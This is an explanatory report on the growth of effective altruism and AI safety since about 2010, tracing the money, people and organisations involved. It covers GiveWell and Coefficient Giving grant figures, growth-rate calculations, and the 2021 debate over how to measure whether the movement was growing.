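# The growth of effective altruism and AI safety since about 2010: money, people and organisations

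## What the movement is and how its growth can be counted

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They compare charities and causes by results, give to the ones that do best, and often choose jobs the same way. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research on AI models and through policy, governance and advocacy. The two have grown side by side since about 2010, and much of the early money and staff in AI safety came from effective altruism. But they have different origins, and their growth has to be counted separately.

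The moral argument behind effective altruism goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. The movement added an empirical claim about where the money should go. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compared health programmes in poor countries and showed that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who failed to set priorities could easily lose 99 per cent of the achievable benefit. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls Ord's paper a key early text. If cost-effectiveness varies that much, choosing well can matter more than giving more, and research into charities is worth paying for.

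### The first organisations

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, came first. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), it began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate, found little useful public information, and were refused when they asked private foundations to share theirs. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and left their jobs to work on the project full time.

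A much larger source of money appeared four years later, in 2011, when Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, according to its *About Us* page. It became a separate entity in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the largest funder in both effective altruism and AI safety.

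In Oxford, Ord had decided to give away a large part of his income and found that friends wanted to make a similar promise. He launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. Its members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Volunteers ran it until the summer of 2012. In 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Since about 2015 it has favoured direct work in research, policy and advocacy.

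The two Oxford groups wanted to hire paid staff and needed a legal entity to do so. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* dates the umbrella organisation and the term "effective altruism" to 2011. The directors and a few colleagues chose the name by vote, and did not expect the public to hear much of it. Other names stayed in use for a while. Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight, including "Optimal Philanthropy" and "Efficient Charity", and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he had added that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

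Measures that depend on the name "effective altruism", such as web searches or press mentions, start from almost nothing in about 2012, when GiveWell was already five years old. Their early growth reflects people adopting the name as well as the movement itself growing.

Organised work on the dangers of AI is older than all of these. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. By the institute's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such AI with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to LessWrong, the online forum around which the "rationalist"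 community formed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other early centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford University in 2005. Its first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

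### Where the two overlap, and where they do not

Sandberg, who worked at the Oxford institute, describes "substantial cross-pollination" in which effective altruists took up existential risk and the institute's researchers began to pick topics by asking where their own work would add most. Ord was active in both groups.

According to Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and about $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Effective altruists' money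 arrived when both institutes were well over ten years old, so it paid for the expansion of this line of work, not its creation.

The best evidence of how much effective altruism focuses on AI is a survey of people who take part in the movement. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, drew on about 1,850 responses. AI risks tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, though 35 per cent of respondents called AI a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health. Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources. The average answer gave about 37 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, 24 per cent to near-term work for animals, and 35 per cent to "longtermist" causes, which cover the long-run future and global catastrophes, including those involving AI. On average, then, respondents would give most of the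 movement's resources to causes unrelated to AI.

The movement's apparent priorities depend on who is counted as part of it. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human ones, while the less engaged would give 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. A count limited to committed insiders will therefore show a movement more concerned with AI than a count of everyone who sympathises. Actual spending may differ from these preferences.

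Many people in AI safety do not call themselves effective altruists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, although The Standard describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with it. MIRI's published history, which covers 2000 to 2025, does not mention effective altruism. The Forum essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, and calls the trend "more of a tidal wave". Another Forum post, *Why EA community building*, assumes that many people working on the most important problems do not identify with the movement, and argues that local groups should therefore emphasise ideas more and community less.

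The two posts are weak evidence of the movement's size. Neither gives figures, and the first post's author labels its main scene, a retreat with few vegetarians and little interest in donating, as fictionalised. But the posts do point to a real problem with counting, since an AI safety researcher who stops identifying as an effective altruist but keeps the job reduces the count of effective altruists without changing the count of AI safety workers.

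### Four things that can grow

"Growth" can refer to money, people, organisations or attention, and these need not move together. At the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, grant records alone would not have shown the decline that followed its 2018 grant. That grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, researchers left, and a large part of the grant went unspent. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

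The closure also did not remove those researchers from the field. Many went to other organisations, and the institute's largest team had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That move increased the number of organisations but not the number of people. Mergers have the reverse effect, reducing the number of organisations without removing people. Giving What We Can merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016, got independent leadership again in 2020, and has since become a separate legal entity. A count of organisations would fall by one and later rise by one, even though largely the same people were doing largely the same work.

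Attention is the least steady of the four measures. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 *The Economist* gave effective altruism its cover, an editorial and a long report, and called it the most important idea of the century. According to *The Standard*, a post the month before by the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic with a warning about AI companies, drew more than 100 million views. The fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal champion of the movement whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, also put effective altruism in the newspapers, for reasons that had little to do with growth.

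Measures of growth can differ widely even within one organisation in one year. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that in 2022 engagement on its Forum grew about 2.9 times, connections made at its events grew about fivefold, and a programme for organisers of university groups grew tenfold, to 208 people. The last figure is probably the least informative, because the programme was new and started from a low base.

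### Stocks, flows and growth rates

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount per period. Suppose a company founder owns shares worth $100 million, promises to give all of them away, and donates $5 million in the first year. The stock is $100 million, the flow is $5 million a year, and the payout rate, the share of the stock given away in a year, is 5 per cent. The remaining $95 million of shares then doubles in value to $190 million, and the founder donates another $5 million in the second year. The payout rate falls to 2.6 per cent. Someone who measured philanthropy by the stock would conclude that it had nearly doubled, although charities received the same amount in both years.

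Most figures for money in these two fields fall under three terms:

- **Committed funds** are a stock: wealth whose owners say they will give it away, at today's prices and mostly not yet spent.
- **Grants committed** are a flow: money that a funder promises to recipients in a year, though payment and spending may stretch over several years.
- **Money moved** is also a flow: donations that an organisation directs to the charities it recommends, whether or not the money passes through its own accounts.

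Adding the last two together can count the same dollars twice if one organisation recommends a charity and another makes the grant.

The distinction between stocks and flows applies to people as well. Giving What We Can had 64 members after a year and, according to Oxford University's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015), more than 1,000 by July 2015. Membership is a stock, so it keeps rising as long as more people join than leave, even if fewer join each year than the year before. That slowdown would show only in the flow of new members. The £270 million that the group expected from those 1,000 members is an estimate of their giving over their whole lifetimes, and most of those gifts were decades away.

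To compare series of different lengths, one needs a common rate. The annual growth rate *g* is the constant yearly percentage that would carry a series from its first value to its last:

*g* = (last / first)^(1 / years) − 1

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity needs to double at that rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

For example, an invented funder grants $10 million in 2015, $15 million in 2016, $30 million in 2017, $24 million in 2018 and $40 million in 2019. The series has five values but spans four years, so the formula uses four. The last value is four times the first, so *g* = 4^(1/4) − 1 = 0.414, or 41.4 per cent a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.414 = 0.693 / 0.347, or 2.0 years. This matches the data, since a fourfold rise is two doublings and it took four years.

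Averaging the yearly changes overstates the growth. The changes are +50, +100, −20 and +67 per cent, with a mean of 49 per cent, and four years at 49 per cent would turn $10 million into about $49 million instead of $40 million. The formula avoids that error, but it ignores everything between the first and last years, including the fall in 2018, and the result depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from 2017, the same funder grew from $30 million to $40 million in two years, which is 15.5 per cent a year, with a doubling time of 4.8 years. Young organisations nearly always start small, so measuring from the founding year usually makes their growth look more impressive. Whether any such rate will continue is a separate question that requires forecasting.

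### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two co-founders start the institute that later becomes MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell |
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Good Ventures begin work |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
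| 2015 | The Centre for Effective Altruism begins its EA Global conferences |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell |
| 2021 | Effective altruists dispute whether their movement is still growing |
| 2022 | FTX collapses |
| 2023 | After ChatGPT's success, extinction risk from AI enters wide public debate |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
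| 2026 | Anthropic goes public |

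## GiveWell and Coefficient Giving: growth in grants, 2007 to 2026

Most effective altruist grants have come through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. GiveWell concentrates on global health and poverty. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, started as a project inside GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it funds causes ranging from malaria to farm animal welfare to AI safety.

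In 2007 donors gave $5,500 on GiveWell's recommendation. In 2025 GiveWell directed $427 million and Coefficient Giving more than $1 billion. But GiveWell's total grew little between 2015 and 2019, and the money it raised fell by two-fifths in 2023. Most of the large changes followed decisions by one or a few donors.

### How GiveWell turns research into donations

GiveWell's researchers look for specific programmes that need money, such as bed nets for one region or chlorine for rural water supplies. They estimate how much good a dollar would do in each as a multiple of a fixed benchmark, so a programme at "8x" does eight times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. According to GiveWell (2026), staff opened more than 200 formal investigations in the 2025 grant year and approved 131 grants to 69 organisations. They generally required at least 8x, and the money they granted averaged about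 16x.

GiveWell's staff set the threshold at the level where they think they will have enough money to fund every programme above it. When they expect more donations, they lower it, and more programmes qualify. GiveWell's grants can therefore grow quickly after a large donor pledges money, provided that staff can investigate enough programmes.

Donors can give to one of GiveWell's funds and let its staff choose the charities, pick a recommended charity on GiveWell's website, or pay the charity directly and report the gift. Donors left the choice to GiveWell for about 95 per cent of the money raised in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. Coefficient Giving can accept or refuse the grants GiveWell recommends to it, and generally pays the charities itself. GiveWell's own operations cost $23 million in 2025.

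### How GiveWell Labs became Coefficient Giving

In 2010 donors gave less than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. Much of the growth over the next five years came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Its grants to one recommended charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, rose from $500,000 in 2011 to $22.8 million in 2015. By 2015 it was giving roughly $70 million a year to all of GiveWell's recommended charities. Other donors gave $43 million, according to Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022) in *Outreach Update for Board*, a paper for GiveWell's directors.

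The couple had billions to give away, while GiveWell's list was short and restricted to charities with strong evidence. GiveWell Labs, a research project that GiveWell started in 2011, looked for opportunities outside those limits, in areas such as science and policy. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of GiveWell* dates the project's main growth within GiveWell to 2013 and 2014. The partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate organisation in 2017. In *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote that it would turn seven, ten or thirteen that year, depending on how one counts. Any growth rate measured since its founding therefore depends on which starting year is used.

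After the split, GiveWell's charities had to compete with every other cause for Good Ventures' money. In early 2018 Open Philanthropy said it would put only 10 per cent of its capital into these charities, partly because it was placing more value on the long-term future (Cheney, 2018, *Can this movement get more donors to maximize their impact?*). GiveWell had already noticed that donations from its other donors were flat. In late 2017 it decided to build a fundraising team, with a goal of raising $100 million a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy by the end of 2022. It exceeded that goal in 2020, when it raised $136 million.

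### What sets Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving's budget depends mainly on the plan of Good Ventures' founders to spend their fortune within their lifetimes. A simple formula shows how such a plan turns wealth into an annual budget. If a donor has wealth *W*, earns a return *r* each year on whatever remains, and wants to reach zero after *T* years, the constant amount *S* that the donor can spend each year is:

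*S* = *W* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

Cheney put the couple's net worth at $9 billion in 2018. Assuming a return of 5 per cent after inflation, that sum would pay for about $525 million a year over 40 years, $720 million over 20 years, or $1.17 billion over 10 years. Coefficient Giving's real planning is certainly more complicated, and "within their lifetimes" does not specify *T*. But the budget in this formula is proportional to the fortune, so it can jump without any new donor if asset prices rise or the couple decides to finish sooner.

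*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports more than $650 million of grants for 2022, by far the most up to then. The total for 2024 was again more than $650 million, according to the *Coefficient Giving* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Both figures are rounded minimums, so the total could have changed by some tens of millions. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) says that by 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that its founders' goal required, which helps to explain why giving levelled off. From there the budget could grow only if the fortune grew, the founders chose to spend it faster, or other donors joined.

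GiveWell (2025) attributed a new Coefficient Giving commitment partly to growth in Good Ventures' assets and a wish to spend them faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by the end of 2025 money from other donors had more than doubled to over $200 million, and total giving had risen by more than 50 per cent to over $1 billion.

Other donors had supplied about 15 per cent of the 2024 total, or roughly $100 million. Good Ventures therefore gave about $550 million in 2024 and about $800 million in 2025. On these rounded figures, it accounts for around 70 per cent of the increase, although Coefficient Giving has made real progress in attracting other donors.

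### Why GiveWell's figures differ

GiveWell's reports give at least four totals for 2025, and each is correct for what it counts.

| Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $616 million | All money raised, including $100 million from Coefficient Giving |
| $516 million | Money raised from everyone else |
| $427 million | Funds directed: grants, plus gifts to a recommended charity that the donor picked |
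| $418 million | Grants approved |

The gap between money raised and money directed comes mostly from timing. GiveWell now plans to enter each year with enough money for that year's grants, so a gift often pays for a grant a year later. It began 2025 with $413 million in hand or pledged. The move towards this system distorted the figures for 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it raised $355 million but directed only $197 million. In 2024 the amount it directed doubled, while the amount it raised grew by 17 per cent, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2024*.

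GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it commits the money, and some conditional grants may never be paid out completely. GiveWell's year runs from February to January because donations cluster around the New Year, and a calendar year would split the giving season.

The figures also differ because definitions changed. Up to 2020 GiveWell reported "money moved", which combined the money it raised with the money it directed. GiveWell (2022) said it dropped the measure to describe its work more clearly. GiveWell told a board member that money moved for 2020 was $243 million and funds raised were about $268 million. Arjmand and Hassenfeld put funds raised that year at $236 million because they left out charities that GiveWell no longer prioritised.

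In 2025 GiveWell did less to trace donations made directly to charities, which are hard to verify. It reported that funds raised grew by 49 per cent, but estimated that the figure would have been about 54 per cent if it had used the same method in both years.

### The yearly figures

Amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a year without a comparable figure. The first three columns of amounts are GiveWell's own measures. The fourth is the part of GiveWell's total that came from Coefficient Giving, or from Good Ventures before the split. The last is the total that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes.

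| Year | Money moved | Funds raised | Funds directed | From Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.006 | – | – | – | – |
| 2008 | 0.013 | – | – | – | – |
| 2009 | 0.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 1.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 5.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 9.6 | – | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 18 | – | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 32 | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 114 | – | – | about 70 | – |
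| 2016 | 92 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 121 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 125 | 151 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 138 | 179 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 225 | about 268 | – | 100 | – |
| 2021 | – | 595 | over 500 | 300 | – |
| 2022 | – | 603 | 425 | 350 | over 650 |
| 2023 | – | 355 | 197 | 100 | – |
| 2024 | – | 415 | 397 | 108 | over 650 |
| 2025 | – | 616 | 427 | 100 | over 1,000 |
| 2026 | – | – | over 400 by mid-year | – | – |

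The money moved column adds up donations charity by charity. GiveWell's headline totals for 2018 to 2020 are higher, at $141 million, $152 million and $243 million, probably mainly because from 2018 they also include grants to develop new charities.

### Growth in steps

The annual growth rate changes completely with the period chosen.

| Period | Measure | Change ($ million) | Annual growth rate |
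|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | GiveWell, money moved | 1.8 to 114 | 130% |
| 2015–2019 | GiveWell, money moved | 114 to 138 | 5% |
| 2019–2021 | GiveWell, funds raised | 179 to 595 | 82% |
| 2021–2024 | GiveWell, funds raised | 595 to 415 | −11% |
| 2024–2025 | GiveWell, funds raised | 415 to 616 | 49% |
| 2022–2024 | Coefficient Giving, total | over 650 to over 650 | about 0% |
| 2024–2025 | Coefficient Giving, total | over 650 to over 1,000 | over 50% |

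From 2010 to 2015, GiveWell's "money moved" doubled every ten months on average. At the growth rate of the next four years, doubling would have taken 14 years. Growth from money moved in 2010 to funds raised in 2025 averages about 48 per cent a year, but yearly changes ranged from a rise of 259 per cent in 2015 to a fall of 41 per cent in 2023.

Good Ventures was the main cause of the 2015 jump, but not of all the growth before it. Without its money, GiveWell's total would still have risen from $1.8 million to $43 million in five years, or 89 per cent a year. Other donors' total then stayed flat in 2016 and 2017, so the dip and recovery in those years came almost entirely from Good Ventures.

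GiveWell told its board that Coefficient Giving had raised its contribution from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, and tentatively planned to give $500 million in each of the following two years. Other donors also gave more, but much of the increase came from very few people. Arjmand and Hassenfeld traced $104 million of growth in donations made through GiveWell, of which $53 million was one gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They could attribute only about $10 million to GiveWell's fundraising and publicity. A test of direct mail cost $190,000 and brought in $40,000.

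The plan for $500 million a year was dropped in 2022. In June of that year, GiveWell cut its forecast of total funds raised from $700–800 million to $500–600 million, mainly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had lost value (*Organizational Updates*, 2022). Coefficient Giving gave $350 million in 2022 and $100 million in 2023. GiveWell calculated that this $250 million cut accounted for the whole $248 million fall in its funds raised in 2023. All other donors together gave about $255 million that year, slightly more than in 2022.

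Coefficient Giving's contribution barely changed in 2025, and most of the growth in money given through GiveWell came from other wealthy donors instead. The number of people and foundations in this group, which gave at least $1 million each, rose from 26 to 39. Their donations rose from $151 million to $360 million, which accounts for 87 per cent of the growth.

Donations through GiveWell more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, from $216 million to $496 million, while the number of identified donors fell by 16 per cent. GiveWell counted 41,862 identified donors in 2021, 30,777 in 2024 and 35,098 in 2025. The growth in money is therefore weak evidence about whether more people were taking up effective giving.

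### Counting the same money twice

Grants that Coefficient Giving makes on GiveWell's recommendation appear in both organisations' totals. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and the $427 million that GiveWell directed add up to about $1.43 billion. GiveWell used $128 million of Coefficient Giving's money for grants that year, so the combined figure should be nearer $1.3 billion.

Even this correction is approximate, because the two organisations may record the same money in different years. For 2024 there are three candidates for the overlap:

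- GiveWell counted $108 million from Coefficient Giving as funds raised.
- Open Philanthropy, as it then was, said that it had directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommended.
- GiveWell said that it had used about $45 million of the funder's money for grants.

These figures do not contradict each other, because money can be promised, paid and allocated to a particular programme in different years. But the two organisations' combined grants for 2024 could be about $960 million, if one subtracts $87 million, or about $1 billion, if one subtracts $45 million.

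Over longer periods the two organisations' totals overlap substantially. Coefficient Giving has directed over $5 billion since 2014, and GiveWell had directed more than $3.5 billion by September 2026. Adding these to get $8.5 billion double-counts at least several hundred million dollars and probably more than $1 billion, since GiveWell's funds raised between 2020 and 2025 alone included about $1.06 billion from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell has also funded Coefficient Giving on a small scale, granting it $1.85 million in December 2025 for follow-up studies of education trials.

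Some organisations avoid double counting by leaving money out. The Life You Can Save's *Money Moved 2024* (2025) excludes donations made through GiveWell, even where the organisation believes it influenced the donor. A total from Coefficient Giving's public grants database would miss much of the recent growth, because the database has generally omitted money from donors other than Good Ventures.

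### Why giving jumped in 2025 and 2026

Both organisations say the latest increase in grants happened because donors had more money to give and there were more good uses for it. Cuts to government aid created some of these uses. In early 2025 the United States froze payments and ended many health projects abroad. GiveWell responded with 25 grants worth $53 million for work including malaria programmes, health supplies and advice to governments.

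These grants made up 13 per cent of the $418 million that GiveWell approved in its 2025 grant year. The cuts also affected many other programmes that it supports, so their full effect was larger. But they explain why money was needed and do not fully explain why donors gave it. Coefficient Giving likewise named cuts in government aid as one source of good opportunities, along with new technologies and its own years of hiring and research. It also more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, an increase unrelated to aid.

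In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. GiveWell had not expected this support to continue past 2025. It continued because Good Ventures' assets had grown and because Coefficient Giving now estimated that GiveWell's weakest acceptable grants were about as cost-effective as those in the rest of its global health work. Coefficient Giving expected the $175 million to be a little over 10 per cent of its giving in 2026, which implies a planned total of roughly $1.6 billion.

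Around the middle of 2026, the commitment to GiveWell grew to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes it as "near-term" funding, without a split by year. This promise of future money differs from GiveWell's total grants for 2026, which will draw on many donors and which GiveWell expects to approach or exceed $1 billion. By mid-2026 GiveWell had already committed over $400 million, against a February goal of $500 million or more for the whole year.

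GiveWell also cites changes it made itself. Its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, and its staff now look for larger grants, with nearly three times as much for malaria as in 2025. Early in 2026 it lowered its threshold from 8x to 6x, which it estimates may add around $90 million of grants. By mid-year it had also made about $50 million of grants in direct response to aid cuts. Grants of $1 billion would be $580 million more than in 2025, and these two amounts would cover only about a quarter of that increase, even if they do not overlap. Most of the rest depends on the larger team and on donors willing to fund the grants it finds.

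GiveWell has aimed for this level before. In November 2021, when Coefficient Giving was planning to give it $500 million a year, GiveWell set a target of directing $1 billion a year by 2025, but it reached $427 million.

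## The 2021 dispute over whether effective altruism was still growing

In March 2021, a blogger writing as Applied Divinity Studies asked why effective altruism had stopped growing, basing the claim partly on GiveWell's flat years between 2015 and 2019. Four months later, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that the wealth committed to the movement had more than quadrupled since 2015. The blogger had looked mainly at yearly attention and grants, while Todd had looked mainly at the movement's total money and people.

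### The case that growth had stopped

The argument rested on three data series. The amount of money GiveWell directed to charities jumped in 2015 and then rose only slightly. Coefficient Giving's grants peaked in 2017 and levelled off. Google searches for "effective altruism" climbed quickly from 2013, peaked in 2017 and fell back to roughly their 2015 level. Membership of Giving What We Can was still rising, but the blogger discounted this because the figure was a cumulative total.

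Meanwhile, several organisations had been paying for growth. 80,000 Hours listed movement building among its highest priorities, and Coefficient Giving had begun to fund it around 2016. The blogger gave no total for this spending, but asked in a follow-up, *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth* (2021), why it had not shown up in some measures of growth.

One speculative answer was that some people are receptive to these ideas almost from the start, others never will be, and most of the receptive people had already heard of them by 2015. Letters from readers gave this some support. Several wrote that the ideas had felt obvious at once, and the organiser of one local group reported speaking to more than 800 people over the years with only marginal results. The blogger warned that these readers were not a random sample. The explanation also fits poorly with 80,000 Hours' estimate that only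 about 10 per cent of American college graduates had heard of effective altruism, though the most receptive graduates were probably overrepresented among them.

In *Why does Applied Divinity Studies think EA hasn't grown* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace objected to the data because two of the three series largely track the same funder, Coefficient Giving. Both flattened when it kept its spending steady. Its budget depends mainly on one couple, which makes it poor evidence of how many people belong to the movement. GiveWell's series also ended in 2019, just before Coefficient Giving raised its contribution from $54 million to $100 million.

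That left the Google searches, which Grace accepted as mild evidence that attention had fallen since 2017. But Grace estimated that Giving What We Can's membership had grown about sevenfold since 2015. Membership is a cumulative measure, which suits the question because the size of a movement is also cumulative. Grace concluded that the evidence mildly favoured growth but was too limited to settle much.

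The blogger accepted most of this and concluded that the movement was stagnating in some ways but not in others. Peter Hurford of the research group Rethink Priorities had compiled a wider set of measures for 2015 to 2018, and these were mixed too. Visits to 80,000 Hours' website and sign-ups to its newsletter had risen, but views of the Wikipedia article on effective altruism and visits to GiveWell's website had not.

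### Todd's estimate of the money

Todd published his own figures in July 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* He compared the movement to an economy, whose output depends on capital (committed funds), labour (committed people) and productivity (the quality of its ideas). He preferred to measure growth by total funds committed rather than yearly spending, because the total determines how much the movement can eventually spend and donors may have good reasons to wait. He warned that the figures were "extremely rough" and that he had not checked them with the donors.

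| Donors | Committed funds ($ billion) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving | 22.5 | 90% of Dustin Moskovitz's $25 billion net worth |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's net worth of about $16 billion |
| Other GiveWell donors | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly far too low |
| Founders Pledge members | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion in pledges |
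| Giving What We Can members | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, less 80% for people who drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | Could be wrong by $10 billion |

The rows measure different kinds of money. The first two are mainly the market value of company shares, which the owners could not have sold quickly without lowering the price. The GiveWell row converts future donations into a lump sum. Todd gave a discount rate of 4 per cent, at which $100 million a year for ever is worth $2.5 billion, but his figure of $3.3 billion fits a rate of 3 per cent, or donations that grow by 1 per cent a year. The difference has little effect on the total, since two groups of donors account for 85 per cent of it.

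Todd guessed that the total in 2015 was about $10 billion, of which Moskovitz's fortune made up $8 billion. He put growth since then at 37 per cent a year, counting five years. A 4.6-fold rise over five years is 36 per cent a year. But 2015 to July 2021 is closer to six years, which lowers the rate to 29 per cent. Without FTX, which did not exist in 2015 and failed in 2022, the six-year rate is about 20 per cent.

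Todd estimated that donors were giving about $420 million a year. About 60 per cent went through Coefficient Giving, 20 per cent came from GiveWell's other donors and 20 per cent from everyone else. His estimate for 2015 was $160 million, which implies growth of 21 per cent a year over five years. The $420 million estimate relied largely on Coefficient Giving's average grants for 2017 to 2019, so it describes a somewhat earlier period than his estimate of the stock of funding, and donations may have grown faster than 21 per cent a year.

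Dividing $420 million by $46.1 billion gives a payout rate of 0.9 per cent, which Todd put at just over 1 per cent. That was low even by the standards of people who favour saving money to give later. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median answer was that donors should give away 3 per cent of their capital a year. Much of the growth in the stock came in 2020 and 2021, after the period that the $420 million covers, and FTX's founders had so far given only millions a year, so the low rate did not mean that donors had cut their giving.

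### Counting people from a survey

Nobody keeps a register of effective altruists, so Todd relied on a method from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, an analysis by David Moss. Anyone could take the survey, and Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports 2,513 valid responses. To estimate the whole population from the responses, Moss needed to know what share of it had answered.

Respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. People at level 1 had only heard of effective altruism. Those at level 3 had followed several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes considered the movement's principles when choosing a career or a charity. Level 4 was for people who had done things such as attending a conference or applying for career coaching, and level 5 was for those who helped to lead a local group or worked for one of the movement's organisations. Moss called people at levels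 4 and 5 highly engaged, while Todd called everyone at level 3 or above active.

Moss then looked for groups whose size he could find out independently:

- In a chat group for staff of three of the movement's organisations, 11 of 28 people who answered a poll had taken the survey, or 39 per cent.
- The survey had 613 respondents who said they were members of the Effective Altruism Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, or 40 per cent.
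- It had 907 members of local groups, while organisers estimated 2,124 regular attendees, or 43 per cent.

He settled on 40 per cent. The sample contained 926 highly engaged people, and 926 / 0.40 = 2,315.

The three checks agree closely, but all of them cover people who are easy to reach. The result for Giving What We Can's members was very different. Only 843 of about 4,400, or 19 per cent, had appeared in the 2018 survey, which would imply a movement of around 13,000 people. Moss rejected that rate because many people who sign the pledge take no further part in the movement. This is sensible, but the estimate therefore covers the organised community and leaves out many people who give in the way the movement recommends.

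Moss had no comparable check for level 3, where he expected a lower response rate. The sample included about 733 people at that level. The first two rows below are his calculations, and the last two apply the same arithmetic to other response rates.

| Response rate, levels 4–5 | Response rate, level 3 | Highly engaged people | All active people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 2,315 | 4,758 |
| 40% | 10% | 2,315 | 9,645 |
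| 50% | 30% | 1,852 | 4,295 |
| 30% | 10% | 3,087 | 10,417 |

His central estimate of 6,500 active people, with a 90 per cent interval of 4,700 to 10,000, corresponds to a level 3 response rate of about 18 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on that rate, which nobody had measured.

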